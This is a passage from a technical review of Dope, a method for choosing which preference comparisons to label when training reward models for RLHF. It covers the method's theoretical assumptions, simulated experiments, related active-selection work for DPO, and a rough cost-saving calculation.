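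The paper's plug-in test seems to break the assumption that the true weights, estimated weights and features all have length at most one. Under that assumption, the squared error on a pair could not exceed 16, but three of the four plug-in designs averaged 30 or more.

The proofs also assume that each list receives exactly its planned share of the budget, and that this share is a whole number of queries, whereas Dope draws lists at random. With 36 features, an optimal design may need up to 666 lists, and a budget of 100 can't give each of them even one query. The authors reply that every allocation can be rounded up, but this could turn a budget of 500 into 1,166 queries. Standard results on random matrices could probably extend the theorem to random draws when *n* is large, but the paper doesn't include such a proof.

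### The worst list or the average list

Dope minimises the largest uncertainty of any list, which doesn't necessarily minimise the average. If the odd list in the three-feature example gets a share *p* of the queries, the average uncertainty over all 100 lists is 1 + 0.99/(1 − p) + 0.01/p. Uniform sampling and the optimal design both give an average of 3, while the lowest possible average is about 2.2.

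The identity in the proof of the equivalence theorem weights each list by its own probability, so under uniform sampling the average over all lists is exactly *d*. Under the optimal design, no list exceeds *d*, so the average cannot either. With an exact optimal design, Dope therefore at worst ties with uniform sampling on average uncertainty, and it does better whenever at least one list is below *d*.

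This protection does not extend to the ranking loss. Suppose every pair in the example has a gap of 0.2, the noise is normal, and 100 queries follow each design exactly. Under uniform sampling, the chance of misordering a pair is about 8% for each of the 99 ordinary lists and 42% for the odd one, so the expected number of mistakes is 8.3. Under the optimal design, the chance is about 12% for every list, and the expected number of mistakes is 12.4. Dope is therefore more accurate on the odd list but makes about 50% more mistakes overall.

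In the first version of the paper, the ranking loss counted only the mistakes in the worst list, which suits a worst-case design. The final version adds up the mistakes over all lists but keeps the same design. The right choice depends on the use. A developer who worries about rare but important questions, such as requests for medical advice, may well accept more mistakes elsewhere, but only if the important questions also have unusual features.

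### What the theorems leave open

Mukherjee and colleagues prove no lower bounds, so their results don't rule out an algorithm that needs far fewer labels. Thekumparampil and colleagues reuse the ranking-loss bound from the first version of the Mukherjee paper. They call their bound "likely near-optimal" because it depends on the budget, the gaps and the number of features in the same way as a bound for best-arm identification. This is weak evidence, since the best-arm bound is also a guarantee for a particular algorithm, not a limit on what any algorithm can do.

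*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* proves a lower bound for pairwise comparisons on *simple regret*, the largest shortfall between the best answer to a question and the one that the estimated scores rank first. If *d* ≥ 16 and *n* ≥ d², every method has simple regret of at least de⁻⁵/(4√n) on some problem. The squared error in score differences must be at least the square of this, so no method can improve on the d²/n rate for every possible set of answers.

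The constants in the two bounds are far apart, however. With 36 features and 1,296 comparisons, the smallest budget the theorem covers, the lower bound is about 0.002 and the matching upper bound is about 72, even though the shortfall can never exceed 2. The result also doesn't show that Dope minimises the ranking loss, which the paper doesn't claim either.

The guarantees also cover only the *L* lists that the developer started with, whereas a language model in RLHF keeps producing new answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because answers that the data barely cover can get scores that are too high by chance. Their remedy is to lower such scores in proportion to the uncertainty. A good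 design reduces this risk for answers that the developer already has, but the developer can't design for answers that the model hasn't produced yet.

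## What the experiments show about the cost of RLHF data

The guarantees for Dope are too loose to predict how many labels it saves, so the evidence that it saves any comes from simulations. Mukherjee and colleagues ran four experiments with simulated answers instead of human ones, and averaged each over 100 runs. Dope matched the lowest error of the closest competing methods with 40% fewer queries in one synthetic experiment, and with 70% fewer on two public data sets.

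### Four simulations

The two synthetic experiments use 400 questions with four answers each. Every question and answer is a random vector of six numbers, scaled to length one. Multiplying each number in the question's vector by each number in the answer's vector gives 36 features, which capture how the two interact. The researchers also draw the 36 true weights, which make up the vector θ, at random between 0 and 1. The length of θ is therefore about 3.5, although the proofs for rankings assume it is at most one. The simulated annotators give noisy scores in the first experiment and Plackett-Luce rankings in the second.

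The third experiment uses 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a collection of 183,000 questions and chatbot answers. The fourth uses 2,000 questions with two answers each from Anthropic's preference data. For both, the team used an existing text-embedding model, Instructor, to turn each question and answer into 768 numbers. They then used a random projection to reduce these to ten numbers for Nectar and six for Anthropic's data. Multiplying the numbers in pairs, as before, gave 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic's data.

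The experiments compare Dope with four other methods. The first is uniform sampling. The second replaces each list by the average of its answers' feature vectors and computes an ordinary optimal design over the averages. These averages can hide whether a list is informative. A list with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average as a list with two copies of (0.5, 0.5), but ranking the second list gives no information about the weights. The third method groups the lists into clusters by the same averages and samples from the cluster centres. The fourth is APO, which Das et al. (2025) introduced in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. It repeatedly selects the pair whose order is most uncertain for feedback. Since APO works only on pairs, Mukherjee and colleagues split longer lists into pairs, which turns Nectar's 2,000 lists into 20,000 pairs.

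All five methods estimate θ in the same way.

| Experiment | Closest baselines | Queries at their lowest loss | Queries Dope needed to match it | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, scores | Uniform, averaged features, APO | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Synthetic, rankings | Uniform, averaged features, APO | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Nectar | APO | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Anthropic | Uniform, averaged features, APO | 1,000 | 300 | 70% |

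In the first experiment, too, Dope's ranking loss fell fastest, with the same three baselines close behind.

The percentages measure how many fewer queries are needed to reach the same loss. With the same number of queries, the reduction in loss is smaller. If the number of misordered pairs fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of queries, a 70% reduction in queries would correspond to about 45% fewer misordered pairs at the same budget, and a 40% reduction to about 23% fewer. The difference would be smaller still if a baseline's loss had already levelled off.

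The Nectar result may also overstate Dope's advantage. Each Dope query returns the order of five answers, and therefore of ten pairs, while APO selects one pair at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues don't say whether APO then learns the order of only that pair. In Anthropic's data every list is a pair, so the 70% figure there is more convincing.

### What the simulated annotators leave out

For the two public data sets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the original preferences and generated the replies to all the queries with it. The model's weights also define the correct order of the answers. Every reply therefore follows the model that Dope assumes, and the ranking loss measures how well each method recovers the fitted weights, not how well it predicts what people prefer. If annotators rejected an answer for a factual error that six numbers can't represent, the simulated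 replies would not reflect that preference. The team doesn't report how often the fitted model agrees with the original labels.

Nectar's original rankings didn't come from people either. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe Nectar as synthetic data, in which several language models wrote the answers and a judge ranked them. Only the fourth experiment starts from human preferences.

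The compression makes the problem much smaller than it would be in practice. Without it, there would be 768 × 768 = 589,824 features instead of 36. With 36 features, 300 queries is about eight per weight. A reward model with 4,096 numbers in its last layer, a plausible size for a language model, would need about 34,000 queries to keep the same ratio. The 70% saving might hold at that scale, but the experiments don't test it.

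A simulated annotator can also give a new response each time it is given the same list, whereas real preference datasets usually contain one label per pair.

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train a language model, and they left reward models for language models to future work. They also didn't get permission to release their code, which makes the results harder to check.

### Carrying the design over to DPO

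Many developers now train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO treats the language model's own probabilities as scores. The score of answer y to question x is, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to x,

β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β controls how closely the first should stay to the second. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely. The developer then fits these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, just as for a reward model.

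Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) apply D-optimal design to this method in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They treat the network as linear in its last layer, so the difference between two scores is again a weighted sum of feature differences, plus a term for the original model. One version of their algorithm chooses which comparisons to send to annotators. Another uses preferences the developer has already collected to improve the design, which helps when there is too little computing power to train on all of them.

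Kveton and colleagues also make the budget more realistic by allowing each question to be asked at most once, but their proof must then assume that the questions and answers are sufficiently diverse. Under that assumption, the error in the estimated log-odds falls as d/√n, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the d²/n rate for Dope's squared error. They report that the method works well both on models that match the theory and on large language models.

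Linearising the network is the weak point. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) avoids the linear assumption by using a selection rule for non-linear rewards, computed from the language model being trained, and reports better results than existing selection methods on real preference data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Ji, He and Gu report that their version of DPO, which collects labels only when the model is uncertain, beat standard DPO with half the human labels. These results make it more plausible that careful selection can save labels in language-model training, but they are not results for Dope.

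### Near-ties or clear winners?

D-optimal design selects pairs based only on uncertainty, so it can keep selecting pairs whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that those labels should go to nearly tied pairs instead.

Suppose there are 36 pairs, each informative only about its own weight. The gap is 1 for 35 of them and 0.1 for the last. The number of labels needed to order a pair grows roughly as one over the squared gap, so if an easy pair needs one unit of labels, the hard pair needs 100. A design that treats all pairs alike must keep labeling every pair until the hard one is ordered, which takes 36 × 100 = 3,600 units. A method that drops each pair once its order is clear needs 35 + 100 = 135 units.

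Zhao and Jun's practical algorithm selects the pair with the largest value of uncertainty minus estimated gap. They tested it on Anthropic's data with the original human labels, training a linear reward model on embeddings from a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while Zhao and Jun's algorithm stayed ahead throughout. A rule that always selects the pair closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later.

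This is the closest thing to a test of Dope's criterion on real labels, and the strong early results are encouraging because Dope is meant for small budgets. However, the tested version differs from Dope in that it adds one pair at a time, whereas Dope computes the whole distribution in advance. Zhao and Jun attribute the later slowdown to the design's failure to use the labels, but their formula for this baseline uses the current estimate of the weights, so the explanation may be incomplete.

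Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors also had each trained reward model pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new questions, and used two larger reward models to judge the picks. Their method again performed best, but its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals in this test include zero.

Melikidze and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite choice of pairs. Their system collects answers from 30 language models, predicts how good each answer is, and requests labels for pairs where one answer is probably much better than the other. In their experiments, where a language model supplied the labels, these pairs produced better models than pairs chosen for their uncertainty alone, and the system matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

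Part of the disagreement may come from different goals. Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly, including the close ones, while a model in training may learn more from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one. But Melikidze and colleagues' method also did better on tests of reward models, so different goals can't fully explain the disagreement. Dope doesn't use the expected gap, so it favors neither close pairs nor clear contrasts.

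### When random selection is enough

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the result least favourable to active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They ran DPO on four models with up to seven billion parameters. At each step, the model in training wrote several answers to each question, and they chose which pairs of answers to label either at random or with an active rule. Reward models and GPT-5 models labelled the pairs.

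The active rule gave no consistent advantage. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs, but only 66% of the time after training on actively chosen ones. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the figures were 61% for random pairs and 62% for actively chosen ones. Each percentage is an average of three runs. Active selection did help a small Gemma model: under two of the judges, it lost about 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks after training on random pairs, but almost nothing after training on actively chosen ones.

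Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule. It keeps the questions on which the model's answers are least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. This rule can choose many pairs that provide the same information, which an optimal design avoids. Their explanation for the result could still apply to Dope. They suggest that new answers from the model being trained are varied enough for a random sample to cover them well, and when features cover the space evenly, uniform sampling is already close to optimal.

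Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle against 9 on an Nvidia H200 processor. These times include generating the answers and updating the model as well as selecting the pairs. Dope computes its design once, so it wouldn't add this time at every step. The extra time would matter little with human annotators. If an H200 rents for 3 dollars an hour (an assumed price), the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a single label costs 1.30 dollars, and each cycle needs a whole batch of them.

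### Designing for the final model

Developers usually want accurate rankings only as a means to a better language model. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore choose comparisons for their effect on the model DPO produces. They contrast this with the ranking objective of Mukherjee and colleagues.

They prove that the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable one is proportional, up to constants, to

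tr(I V⁻¹) / n

Here V plays the same role as Dope's design matrix, and I is the Fisher information of the language model, which measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the model's answers. The formula appears in both an upper and a lower bound, so no training method can avoid it under the bounds' assumptions.

To see how the two criteria differ, suppose there are two weights and each comparison gives information about one of them. If a share *p* of the labels goes to the first weight, V has *p* and 1 − *p* on its diagonal. The D-optimal design has *p* = 1/2. If the first weight matters nine times as much for the model's answers, the shortfall is proportional to 9/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*), which is 20 at *p* = 1/2 but only 16 at its minimum, *p* = 3/4. The D-optimal design would therefore need 25% more labels than the best split to produce an equally good model.

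The ideal design depends on the weights of the final model, which the developer doesn't know. Han and colleagues use the weights of the model before training instead, reasoning that DPO keeps the two models close. They prove that the resulting design is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two models are.

In their first language-model test, Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors selected 175 of 1,000 candidate comparisons to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. The selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and closeness to the original model than the first 175 candidates did. The team then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs available in Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, picked the answers of the model trained on selected pairs more often at both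 budgets and all three sampling temperatures.

Unlike Dope's own experiments, the Anthropic test uses original human labels and trains a full language model. But its baseline used arbitrary pairs, so the result doesn't show that the new criterion beats D-optimal design. The test also used half or more of the pool, so it gives little evidence about the small budgets Dope is intended for.

### A rough cost calculation

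A developer saves the price of a label times the number of labels avoided, minus the extra cost of generating, embedding and selecting candidates. The following figures are only illustrative and assume that the result on Anthropic's data holds, so 300 chosen labels replace 1,000 random ones.

Dope requires all 4,000 candidate answers before the design can be computed, and they cost 4 dollars at an assumed tenth of a cent each. Mukherjee and colleagues' timings suggest that computing the design for 2,000 lists would take about two minutes, so one more dollar should cover the computation and the embeddings. The label prices below come from estimates by Banerjee and colleagues and the Skywork team, and the lowest is for using a language model as the judge.

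| Price per label | 1,000 random labels | 300 chosen labels | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $1,300 | $390 | $905 |
| $0.70 | $700 | $210 | $485 |
| $0.10 | $100 | $30 | $65 |
| $0.02 | $20 | $6 | $9 |

Selection is cheap, but none of these savings would cover the cost of an engineer to set it up. Suppose a larger project buys 100,000 labels at 1.30 dollars each, or 130,000 dollars in total, and spends 10,000 dollars on engineering and 500 on candidates and computation. Dope breaks even if it saves about 8% of the labels. A 70% saving would produce a net gain of 80,500 dollars, while a 5% saving would lose 4,000. At ten cents a label, all the labels would cost 10,000 dollars, so no saving could cover the 10,500 spent on setup and selection. Some other expenses, such as agreeing on instructions with a data vendor, stay the same however few labels the developer buys.

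A developer therefore needs to estimate how much Dope would save, and can get a first indication before paying for any labels. The worst-case uncertainty g(π) of a sampling distribution π depends only on the features, and its lowest possible value is *d*. If g(π) for uniform sampling is close to *d*, Dope has little to improve. A much larger value suggests that Dope could help more, but a few unusual lists could be the cause, so a small pilot with real annotators would still be worthwhile.
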